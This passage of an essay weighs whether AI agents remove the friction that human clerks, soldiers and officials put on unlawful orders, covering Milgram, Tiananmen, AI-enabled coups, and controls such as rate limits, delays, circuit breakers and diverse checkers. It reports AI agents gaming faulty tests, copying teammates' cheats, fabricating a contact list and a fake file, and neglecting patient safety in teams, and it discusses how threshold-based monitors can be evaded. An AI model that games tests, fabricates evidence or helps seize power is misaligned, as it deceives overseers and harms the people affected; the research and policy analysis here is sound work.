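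There are good reasons not to rely on those numbers. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb, quoted in Medical Xpress (2024), objects that Milgram ran the distance experiments separately, at different times, and only with men, so something other than distance may explain the results. The groups were also small. The drop from 26 to 12 is unlikely to be chance, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 to 55 percentage points, and the difference between 26 and 25 is not meaningful. When Haslam and colleagues analysed all 21 versions together, closeness to the learner still predicted who would stop, as did having someone else give the shocks. Milgram tested women only with the learner in another room, and they obeyed about as often as men.

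Other critics doubt that the participants thought they were hurting anyone. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to interviews that 91 participants gave straight after the experiment. Most of the participants doubted that the learner had been seriously harmed. If they really doubted it, Milgram's rates overstate how many people will knowingly injure a stranger. This matters less for how to organise an office, because distance may work partly by making harm harder to believe in, and a clerk who never meets a claimant can also easily believe that nobody is suffering much.

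The participants' obedience was also less complete than the totals suggest. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports on a new analysis that found people who seemed to obey broke the rules of the procedure most of the time. According to Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, the researchers, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy, studied recordings of 136 sessions. Some participants, for example, flipped the switch without announcing the voltage as required. This resembles the foot-dragging of reluctant officials, except that it would not have helped a real victim.

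Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram eventually concluded that they had come to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018), which repeated the experiment with a virtual learner, calls his findings compelling but his explanation "increasingly unconvincing". But a manager can notice that complaints fall after the agency closes its public counter without knowing which theory is right. Some protection remained even at the greatest distance, since 14 of the 40 men who could neither see nor hear the learner stopped before 450 volts.

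### Stimulants

Drugs come closer to acting on the human limit itself than distance or technology do. Between April and July 1940, a period that included the invasion of France, the German army and air force received more than 35 million methamphetamine tablets, mostly under the brand name Pervitin. Soldiers took the tablets so they could march and drive through the night.

Pervitin postponed the need for sleep but did not remove it. Men who had taken it for days needed a long time to recover, some became dependent, and some died of heart failure. In 1941 the German government brought the drug under its opium law, though the military continued to use it.

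A drug could do even less for the head of the benefits agency. If it kept the clerks working at full speed for 20 hours a day instead of eight, the order would still take eight working days instead of 20. A clerk on the drug could also refuse the order or leak it to a journalist.

### The general who refused

Replacing a person bypasses all of that person's limits at once, including their conscience. On 18 May 1989, China's leaders were preparing to impose martial law on Beijing, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks. Officers summoned Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Group Army, from the hospital where he had just passed a kidney stone. They told him to send about 15,000 armed troops into the city.

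Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives an English transcript of Xu's secret court-martial. Xu told the judges he had argued that the protests needed a political solution, and that soldiers would find good and bad people mixed together in a crowd. When a superior insisted that the order had to go through Xu, he replied that his superiors could appoint him and also dismiss him. According to the indictment, he also asked them to "find someone else", but he told the court he did not clearly remember saying so.

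His refusal was narrower than its later fame suggests. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar but said he would not take part. He testified that he thought the unit should carry out the order and was refusing only for himself. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) adds that the next day, after an officer pleaded with him, he agreed to stay with the army if it went in. By then his superiors had lost patience, and they cut off his contact with his officers and later detained him.

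Xu's superiors got around his refusal by sending in the 38th Group Army under a new commander. On the night of 3 June, 16 days after Xu refused, it became notorious for shooting bystanders as well as people who resisted. Soldiers killed hundreds of people in Beijing that night and the next day, and some estimates run into the thousands. The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison, according to The New York Times. He kept his scruples, and in 2011 he told a Hong Kong newspaper that he had no regrets.

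His refusal still caused the leaders trouble. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014), which draws on army documents and interviews, reports that it made them fear the army might split and helped persuade them to mobilise between 180,000 and 250,000 troops. To counter rumours that officers of the 38th had resigned en masse, the army assembled its officers to condemn their former commander and pledge obedience. A radar operator in another army took extra ammunition because he was afraid his unit would have to fight the 38th.

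Replacing Xu also left every other soldier free to refuse. The commander of the radar operator's division, Xu Feng, kept his troops in the eastern suburbs and pretended the radio had broken down. Seven senior commanders signed a petition asking the leadership to withdraw the troops. The historian Wu Renhua told The New York Times that the leaders may have briefed generals one by one to keep them from sharing their doubts. Milgram's results suggest that this would have been shrewd, since his participants were far more likely to stop after seeing someone else stop.

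### AI in place of supporters

China's leaders could replace a general only with another general, who might also have refused. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what could happen if AI could do the job instead. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all of their work while being loyal to a single person, so a leader who wanted to seize power would no longer have to win anyone over. Strikes would lose their force because machines could do the strikers' jobs, and after taking power the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

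In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how officers in Ghana seized power but eventually handed the government back, because discontent was widespread and the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. He suggests that with capable enough AI, such a government might be able to replace the people who would not cooperate. He also says that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their comrades to oppose it too, which makes them hard to recruit for a coup. Under current law, however, it might be legal to build military robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

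The replacement would not have to be complete. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. In the interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so a small group can succeed by convincing the rest that it has already won. He thinks secret control of 10 percent of a country's military AI systems could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis.

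Nobody has staged such a coup, and the argument depends on machines far more capable than those of April 2025, when Forethought published it. Replacing soldiers would require robots that can do whatever a soldier does. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because lawmakers and the public would press for systems that follow the law. But it warns that a leader might get around that pressure during a war or an emergency, or exploit vague rules about whose orders come first. O'Keefe and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect AI systems to be obedient by default.

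A military robot trained to refuse illegal orders could take over some of Xu's role, and if the training worked, it could be more dependable than a frightened officer. But its refusal would be an imposed friction, like any reluctance that a developer trains in.

### How much harder it used to be

Someone who accepts all these cases can still argue that human limits are dependable, because getting around them has usually been slow, expensive, incomplete or obvious. Investigators had to wait decades for the GPS tracker, Pervitin gave the German army only a few days at a time, and news of a general's refusal spread widely in Beijing. It may have been enough for institutions that escaping the limits took time and attracted attention.

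This is a good reply for most of history, but AI weakens it, most clearly on cost. Cancelling 100,000 claims takes the agency's clerks 4,000 working days, or $800,000 if a clerk costs $200 a day. AI agents do it for $5,000 at five cents a claim, which is 160 times less. Bankston and Soltani would ask a court to step in when the cost falls by a factor of ten.

Adopting AI agents is slow, but the agency can do it long before anyone has an unlawful order to give. It would need months or years to buy a system, connect it to its files and test it. In many countries the contract and the budget would be public, but people would see only a software purchase. In 1989 China's leaders had to find a new commander in the middle of a crisis, with the whole army watching, after the old one refused. An agency that had bought its agents two years before a crisis would already have them in place.

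The agency doesn't have to dismiss anyone either. It can keep all 200 clerks on ordinary work and send only the 100,000 doubtful cancellations to the agents. The clerks would be as slow, varied and stubborn as before, but they would have nothing to refuse because nobody would ask them. Xu's superiors had to ask him, so they and eventually everyone else found out that he objected. This partial bypass serves the head's purpose as well as mass redundancies would, and it is harder to notice.

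Some human limits would survive. Evicting a family or guarding a prison takes people who are physically present, and Forethought accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match humans at every task. Human limits are easier to remove from office work. Technicians would still have to keep the agents running, and one of them might notice the order and leak it, but the head would have to worry about only a handful of technicians, who may never look at individual files, instead of 200 clerks who read them all day.

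The first step of the argument therefore holds for lifting limits but not for bypassing them. No head of an agency can remove the clerks' need for sleep or their consciences, but a head can take over an agency where agents do the work and neither limit applies any longer. The predecessor may have bought the agents only to clear a backlog, or to keep up with agencies that already had them. The budget never included the clerks' twenty days or their 200 chances of a refusal, so nobody had to decide to give them up.

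## How rate limits, delays and diversity requirements work on AI agents

An agency that has replaced its clerks with AI agents to process cancellations can try to restore some of the protection by copying what the clerks did without being asked. It can cap the agents' output at what 200 people would manage, delay each cancellation before it takes effect, halt the work when the numbers look unusual, or have different models check the same file.

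Where a designer can put such a limit depends on who governs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) classify agent systems on this basis in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. An organisation that runs every agent itself, like the benefits agency, can build all the limits into its own software. Where agents from several organisations meet, as in an online marketplace, some limits have to be built into the shared platform or written into the rules its members accept. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can impose any limits.

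### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many times an agent can take an action in a given period. If the limit is 5,000 cancellations a day, the software counts each cancellation an agent sends. Once the count reaches 5,000, the software refuses or queues further cancellations until the count resets at midnight.

Suppose a court needs 10 working days to hear the case and halt the order. With a cap of 5,000 a day, the agents will have cancelled 50,000 of the 100,000 claims by then. The number cancelled is the daily cap multiplied by the number of working days the court takes, so a slower court calls for a lower cap. A lower cap also slows lawful orders of the same size.

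| Daily cap | Claims untouched after 10 working days | Working days to complete 100,000 lawful cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Less than 1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 20 |
| 2,500 | 75,000 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 100 |

The cap matches the clerks' daily total but doesn't spread the cancellations over the day as the clerks do. At 28 cancellations a second, agents use up their 5,000 in three minutes. If they start at 11:57 p.m. and the count resets at midnight, they can cancel 10,000 claims in six minutes. The agency can prevent this by spacing the cancellations evenly, at one every 5.8 seconds over an eight-hour day. Then a complaint that arrives at ten in the morning can still affect the afternoon's cancellations.

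The software also has to count the actions of all agents together. If each copy of an agent has its own cap of 5,000, 20 copies can carry out the whole order in a day. Reid and colleagues recommend platform-wide ceilings on how many agents run at once, how often they call on other software, and how much computing power they use. One reason is that agents can start other agents, which may keep running unnoticed after someone stops the first one. A cap in the benefits database would count every cancellation, whichever agent sent it, so the head could not get around it by switching to another model.

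A designer can also charge for each action instead of capping the number. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest very small taxes on dealings between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions. When an action costs almost nothing, they argue, agents may flood one another with offers and requests. They concede that such taxes also carry risks. A tax would do little to deter the head of the benefits agency. Charging a dollar per cancellation would raise the cost of the order from $5,000 to $105,000, but the head would be spending public money, and the money might go straight back to the government.

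A cap can come closer to the old arrangement if it depends on how much people can check. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum workload for each human reviewer. When agents produce more than the reviewers can handle, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. If the agency had ten reviewers who each spent twenty minutes on a file, its agents could cancel only 250 claims a day, and the order would take 400 working days to carry out. The reviewers could object to what they read, but the agency would lose most of the speed it gained by using agents.

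Many limits in agent software are there simply to keep work from going on forever. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a framework for running a company in which the chief executive is the only human. It has three such limits. A task moves up to a higher supervisor after three rounds of review, and it counts as failed if it runs for more than 3,600 seconds. A project pauses when it exceeds its cost budget. The values for review rounds and time are defaults, and whoever runs the framework can configure all three limits.

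Even if nobody changed the defaults, these limits would hardly slow the unlawful order. At 30 seconds a claim, each of 834 copies could finish its 120 claims within an hour. The review limit applies only when a reviewer keeps rejecting the work. A budget of $2,500 would pause the order halfway, at 50,000 claims, but only because someone happened to choose that figure.

### Delays

A delay postpones the effect of actions without limiting their number. The agent enters a cancellation, the software records it with a release date, and the payment stops on that date unless someone withdraws the cancellation first. If the agency's cancellations take effect after 11 working days, a court that blocks them on the tenth day saves all 100,000 payments, even if the agents entered every cancellation in the first hour. That is twice as many as under the cap of 5,000.

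However, a delay can also prevent an early warning. When clerks processed the cancellations, the 25,000 people who lost their payments in the first week could raise the alarm. If the agency keeps the delay secret, nobody goes to court in the first ten days because nobody has lost a payment yet, and on the eleventh day all 100,000 payments stop at once. The delay protects people only if someone outside the agency learns of the order at the start. A rule could require the agency to write to each claimant on the day an agent enters the cancellation, which would warn four times as many people as the clerks' first week of work did.

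Reid and colleagues recommend a similar waiting time, which they call a clearance period, for deals between companies' agents. In their example, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent is negotiating, someone corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A clearance period would let the company cancel before the deal became final, instead of having to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the agent's authority again just before it committed would also have caught the mistake.

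Reid and colleagues propose mandatory transaction delays to address a different danger, in which many agents react to the same signal at once. Suppose thousands of households use agents to find the cheapest energy supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents leave for the next cheapest, which then raises its price too. The delay would come between an agent's decision and the switch itself, giving suppliers, regulators and other agents time to respond before the swings grow. Reid and colleagues place it in the market's shared infrastructure because no single agent can see the whole pattern.

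They give no measurements of how well this works, and a badly designed delay could make matters worse. If every agent waits exactly one day, they all still switch at the same time, but based on yesterday's prices. The delay is more likely to help if suppliers can see how many customers are about to arrive, or if customers' waiting times differ.

All these delays are based on the human habit of sleeping on a decision. A clerk who leaves an unpleasant letter until the morning may decide not to send it. But a queued cancellation stays unchanged unless the software requires a person or an agent to review it before its release date.

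### Circuit breakers

Rate limits and delays apply all the time, whereas a circuit breaker takes effect only when a measurement passes a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think very capable AI may first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills, not as a single model. They propose keeping such agents in a controlled market with built-in circuit breakers.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a scheme that starts with automatic monitoring. The warning signs include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and a burst of newly created tools. In the mildest response, the market charges the fastest agents more, or puts a rate limit on them or on one part of the market. The most severe response pauses all non-essential agent activity. After a halt, the system passes the problem on for analysis, and full activity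 resumes only once the problem has been diagnosed and, if necessary, brought under control. They also propose emergency measures for a sudden jump in the network's abilities, such as disabling the tools that let agents modify themselves. They give no threshold values and report no tests of the scheme.

Suppose the benefits agency normally cancels 200 claims a day. At 1,000 in one day, the breaker slows the agents to 100 cancellations an hour, and at 2,000 it stops them until someone has investigated. Agents carrying out the unlawful order would reach the first threshold in 36 seconds and the second ten hours later. The other 98,000 claims would remain untouched as long as the stop holds, however slow the court is. Normal work never comes near either threshold, so the breaker disrupts the agency's work much less than a permanent cap would.

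The head could avoid the breaker by ordering 900 cancellations a day. The agents would then need 112 working days, and 91,000 claims would be left after the first ten. The threshold would still slow the cancellations, but no alarm would alert anyone to use the extra time. Reid and colleagues advise keeping such thresholds secret from market participants so that their agents cannot exploit them. Keeping them secret is harder when the person giving the order also runs the system.

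A halt creates work for people. Ten reviewers would need eight working days to read 2,000 files at twenty minutes each, probably under pressure from managers to restart the system. Reid and colleagues warn that people who check large volumes of automated work come to trust it too much, and that repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex. They suggest adding known errors to the work under review and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

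The breaker replaces a supervisor who notices that something is wrong and tells everyone to stop. A good supervisor can notice problems that nobody listed in advance. If the head ordered the agents to cancel the benefits of 200 people who had criticised the agency, the day's total would look normal, but a clerk might recognise the names.

### Five checkers

A diversity requirement is meant to recover another human trait, people's tendency to make different mistakes. Törnberg proposes mixed panels of reviewers with two rules. Each reviewer submits a verdict before seeing anyone else's, and the journal records the model behind each verdict, which helps people trace errors that several reviewers share.

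The benefit depends almost entirely on whether the errors are independent. Suppose that five AI checkers examine each cancellation, the majority decides, and each checker is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong together:

- Exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12 percent
- Exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64 percent
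- All five wrong: 0.2⁵ = 0.03 percent

The total is 5.8 percent, so five mediocre checkers together do much better than one. But if they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, and the four extra checkers add expense without reducing errors. Over 100,000 files, the majority would make about 5,800 wrong decisions in the first case and 20,000 in the second. In an intermediate case, where the checkers share a single verdict on half the files and judge the other half independently, the majority is wrong 12.9 percent of the time.

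Shared errors are also harder to spot. If the five checkers err independently, all of them are wrong on only about 32 of the 100,000 files. At least one checker dissents in nearly all of the 5,800 wrong decisions, so a supervisor who looks at split votes might find them. When the checkers' errors coincide, all 20,000 wrong decisions are unanimous.

### Different names, similar errors

Real models fall between these extremes, and in some measurements they are closer to the bad one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models made errors independently and each was right 80 percent of the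 time, their majority vote would be right on more than 99 percent of questions.

For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but voting often failed to select it because the models that were right were in the minority. This is a reason to have people review disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar pattern across companies, on a much smaller scale. It compared GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, six of which all four models got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident. The sample is too small to say how common this is, and the result of at least one comparison could be due to chance. Some of the shared errors may also come from flaws in the questions.

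Kim and colleagues also found some pairs of models whose errors were nearly identical. When two Llama models from Meta were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time, which makes sense because one seems to build on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so in 99.87 percent of such cases, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer who paid for both of those models to get diversity would have gained very little of it.

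Models sold under different names may still make the same errors. Two products may run on the same model, or one may be derived from the other. Models from unrelated companies may have learned from much of the same text, and so may tend to give the same wrong answers. A diversity requirement that specifies only the supplier does not account for these overlaps. The agency would do better to test candidate models on files whose correct outcomes it already knows, and choose models that fail on different files. It would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier updated its model.

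Different models can still come to share an error when they work together. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts while four agents were organising an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent this, because each new agent started from a file that another had left.

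### How cheating spreads

The AI Village incident is only an anecdote, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the same kind of influence in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could honestly fail the test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

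Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether each piece had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents tested at each number.

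| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44 percent is far above the 7 percent for agents working alone. Much of the difference seems to come from telling agents, in a single sentence, that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave lone agents this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when they had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

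In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer read the code and let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated. Similarly, if a circuit breaker halts the work but leaves the bad example in a shared file, the same problem may recur when the agents restart.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with one planted cheater and no labels. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. Nobody cheated on a second problem, so the habit did not always last.

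A rate limit might not have changed any of these percentages. If each round took a day instead of a few minutes, people would have three days to notice and step in, which could be very valuable, but the agents would still see the same code from the same neighbours. A diversity requirement with blind verdicts would help more, because an agent can't copy what it hasn't seen. Blind verdicts work for reviewers, but not for agents that have to build on one another's code.

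Objections also reduced cheating if they came early. When an unlabelled record showed one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two warnings. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, a warning had much less effect, and 82 percent still cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not do the same. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The evidence is also limited because most of the experiments used a single model, most started with a planted cheat, and all involved programming problems with a faulty test. Agents that will game a broken test might still refuse to cancel a disabled person's benefits.

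### When safety is nobody's task

A team of agents can also go wrong without any bad example to copy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on the same model, in which one manager divided the job among eight coders. In one task, the agents had to use 400 patient records to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

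The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost $108,000, and the budget for all 100 patients was $100,000. The agents therefore had to decide how many lives to risk to save money.

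With the most capable model in the study, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing about 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two less capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everyone. They also told the reviewers to think about the safety of the whole system, but none of this reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

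To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these things less often than single agents. Agents in teams tended to stick to their assigned part of the job, even when they saw a problem they would have fixed if working alone. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage over the team was 24 points, which shrank to 4 when the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The behaviours therefore seem to account for most of the gap, but they were not randomly assigned, so other differences may have contributed.

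The manager got the best results by naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file, and writing a document that set out what safety required. Together, these measures raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The lead alone raised it by 26 points, and the document alone by 15.

The pattern was weaker in a second task, where agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The teams again did worse, by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models. But testing, noticing and fixing explained only about 16 percent of the average gap, and that figure was not statistically significant. All the models in both tasks came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

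People also leave problems to one another, as Milgram's participants did when someone else gave the shocks. The benefits clerks had some protection against this because each handled a whole file. If the agency gives one agent the income check, another the tax record and a third the letter, it recreates the arrangement in which teams did badly. A cap would make that team cancel fewer claims a day, but it would not give any agent a reason to ask whether the cancellations were lawful.

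### Slowness without judgement

Each of the 200 clerks took twenty minutes to read a file, which delayed the order. A clerk might also recognise a name, doubt an instruction, warn a colleague or call a newspaper. The agency got all of these abilities whenever it hired someone to process files. Slowing an AI agent to a clerk's pace reproduces the delay but does not by itself add the other abilities.

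The loss can be large. Suppose that each of 200 clerks has a 1 percent chance of reporting the unlawful order to someone outside. If the clerks decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If the agency runs copies of a single model that all respond in the same way, the chance is 1 percent, however many copies there are. The difference is smaller in practice, because clerks influence each other and copies of a model vary, as when 7 percent of Vaid's lone agents cheated. But an agent can alert a newspaper only if its operator has given it a way to send messages outside the agency.

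A delay is still useful when someone else can act during it. The cap of 5,000 saves 50,000 claims because a claimant complains and a judge then has time to act, even though the agents have no opinion about the order. The cap does much less for people who cannot complain, such as claimants too ill to open their letters, and it does little about harm that nobody outside can see. A clerk reading the file might have helped in both cases.

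Designers can try to restore judgement separately. They can make one agent responsible for the lawfulness of the whole operation, as in the sepsis teams, and let any agent stop a file and give a reason, as in Vaid's experiments. They can also send split verdicts to a human reviewer with enough time to read them. A model that objects as consistently as Claude Opus 5.5 did in those 84 cases might be a better safeguard than a frightened clerk, since it would flag every suspicious file, not just the ones that reached a brave person. If it marked all 100,000 cancellations "ABORT", the order would not be carried out for as long as the agency kept using that model.

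## Who can lift a limit, and whether they can bind themselves

The head of the benefits agency decides how long to keep a model that objects, and can also raise any cap that the agency set for itself. The second step of the argument about AI agents generalises from cases like this one to the claim that whoever controls the agents can lift the limits on them. But several parties control an AI agent in different ways, and one party may be unable to lift a limit that another can lift in a minute.

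### Who holds the power

| Who | What they have to do to lift a limit |
|---|---|
| A user, such as an official who gives the agents their tasks | Change a setting that the operator has left open to users |
| The operator, here the agency and its head | Change the agents' configuration, for instance by typing in a higher cap |
| The developer | Retrain the model, if the limit is a trained reluctance, or change the settings of its service |
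| A platform that many operators' agents share | Change the shared software or the rules for members |
| A regulator | Amend the rule or grant an exemption, often after a consultation |
| Several of these jointly | Agree with one another, each by its own procedure |

When several limits apply to an agent at once, the lowest one determines how fast it can work. Suppose the agency sets a cap of 5,000 cancellations a day, the company that hosts the benefits database allows 20,000, and a regulator allows 50,000. Ordinarily only the agency's cap matters, but the head can raise it. The agents can then cancel 20,000 a day and complete the unlawful order in five working days, before a judge who needs ten can act. How well a set of limits protects claimants from the head therefore depends on the lowest limit the head cannot lift.

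A limit often slows one party while another has the power to lift it. For example, a delivery company can fit its vans with a device that keeps them below 60 miles an hour. The drivers cannot switch it off, but the owner can have a mechanic reset it whenever she likes, so it doesn't restrain her. Similarly, the agency's cap slows the agents but doesn't restrain the head, who can lift it. AI agents have sometimes got round limits themselves, but even a limit they couldn't get round would leave the head free to lift it.

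### Hobbes on the sovereign

Perhaps the head could choose to be held back. Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody could do this to himself. In *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that the sovereign of a state, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the state's laws. The argument has four steps:

1. The sovereign can make and repeal laws.
2. So the sovereign can get free of any troublesome law, whenever he likes, by repealing it.
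3. Anyone who can be free whenever he likes is free already.
4. So the laws do not bind the sovereign.

Hobbes also argues, more briefly, that whoever can impose an obligation can cancel it, so an obligation someone has only to himself does not bind him.

If the head takes the place of the sovereign and the cap takes the place of the laws, it follows that the cap never restrained the head, even on days when the head left it alone. The first two steps are plainly true of anyone who can type in a new number. The conclusion depends on the third step, and most of the later dispute is about it.

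Hobbes was content with his conclusion. Elsewhere in Part II of *Leviathan* he writes that a sovereign who accepts being subject to the civil laws acts against his duty, because he gives up powers the state needs to avoid collapsing into war. That reason presumably doesn't apply to a benefits agency, which would survive if its head had to keep to a cap.

He also says that the lawgiver is the one by whose authority a law continues, not the one who first made it. The same reasoning applies to inherited limits. If the head's predecessor introduced the cap, it is now the current head's cap, because it lasts only as long as the current head leaves it in place.

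### Promises to oneself

Moral philosophers have argued about Hobbes's third step in a setting without kings. Suppose a woman promises herself that she will run every morning, and on a wet Tuesday she lets herself off. It is not obvious that the promise ever bound her. In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that the whole idea of a duty to oneself is contradictory. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, quotes Singer's three premises, which say roughly this:

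- If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against the first.
- Whoever has a right can give it up, and so release the other person.
- No one can release herself from a duty.

With a duty to oneself, the same person owes the duty and is owed it. The second premise implies that she can release herself, and the third implies that she can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* compares a duty one can escape at will to a prison with an open gate.

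The most popular reply is that nobody can waive a duty to themselves, such as a duty of self-respect. This may be right about self-respect, but it doesn't apply to a cap, which the head can waive. Muñoz instead rejects the third premise, drawing on G. A. Cohen's reply to Hobbes. Cohen argued that a law binds a sovereign who could repeal it until he repeals it.

To test this, Muñoz writes Hobbes's step in the notation of deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, where the diamond means "permissibly":

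◊◊p → ◊p

In words, if it is permissible to make something permissible, then it is permissible already. Muñoz's counterexample is a law that forbids baking birthday cakes but lets people petition for an exception. A man who has not yet petitioned is free to do so, but he may not bake until he has his exception. So the formula can fail, and Hobbes's third step is not a truth of logic.

A head who could raise the cap but hasn't is therefore not yet free to cancel a 5,001st claim. So if a software fault lets the agents exceed the cap, or a deputy tells them to ignore it, an auditor can say that the agency broke its own rule.

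The cap restrains the head much less, for a reason Muñoz also explains. A sovereign who wants free sandwiches doesn't have to steal them, because he can pass a law that he eats for free. The law against theft gives him a reason not to take the sandwiches without first changing the law, but no reason to leave them alone. Muñoz thinks a real reason against doing something has to be stable, meaning it can't lose its force just because one decides to do it. On this account, the cap restrains the head only by the effort needed to raise it, so if that takes a minute of typing, the cap delays the head by a minute.

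Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, thinks Muñoz concedes too much. People blame those who fail in a duty, and blame makes no sense if they had good enough reason for what they did. Schaab imagines a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his brother mocks it, and then blames himself. If destroying the painting had released him from his duty, he would have nothing to blame himself for.

Schaab also responds to Paul Schofield, who compares a person with a duty she can waive to a detainee holding the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab argues that releasing oneself is harder than turning a key and that an attempt can fail. This argument relies partly on an account by Yuliya Kanygina, who contrasts two people who inject themselves with an experimental drug, a medical student in a fit of bravado and a leading scientist who has thought carefully about the risk. According to Kanygina, only the scientist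 has released herself from the duty not to harm herself.

This is a good reply about morality, but software has no such standards. The head can raise the cap by typing a new number, whether after a month's reflection or out of bravado. For lifting a cap to be as demanding as Schaab thinks self-release is, someone has to build those demands into the procedure.

Schofield's own solution is that people owe some duties to their future selves. A smoker can't get her older self's permission today, because the older self isn't there to give it. Muñoz objects that this would forbid a sensible visit to the dentist, where a patient accepts some pain soon to avoid more pain later. Leuenberger (2025), in *Duties to the unified self*, objects to any theory that divides the self, because a person has interests beyond those of the parts. These objections have less force when the duty belongs to an office,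 because the head of the agency will probably be somebody else in five years.

### Parliaments and their successors

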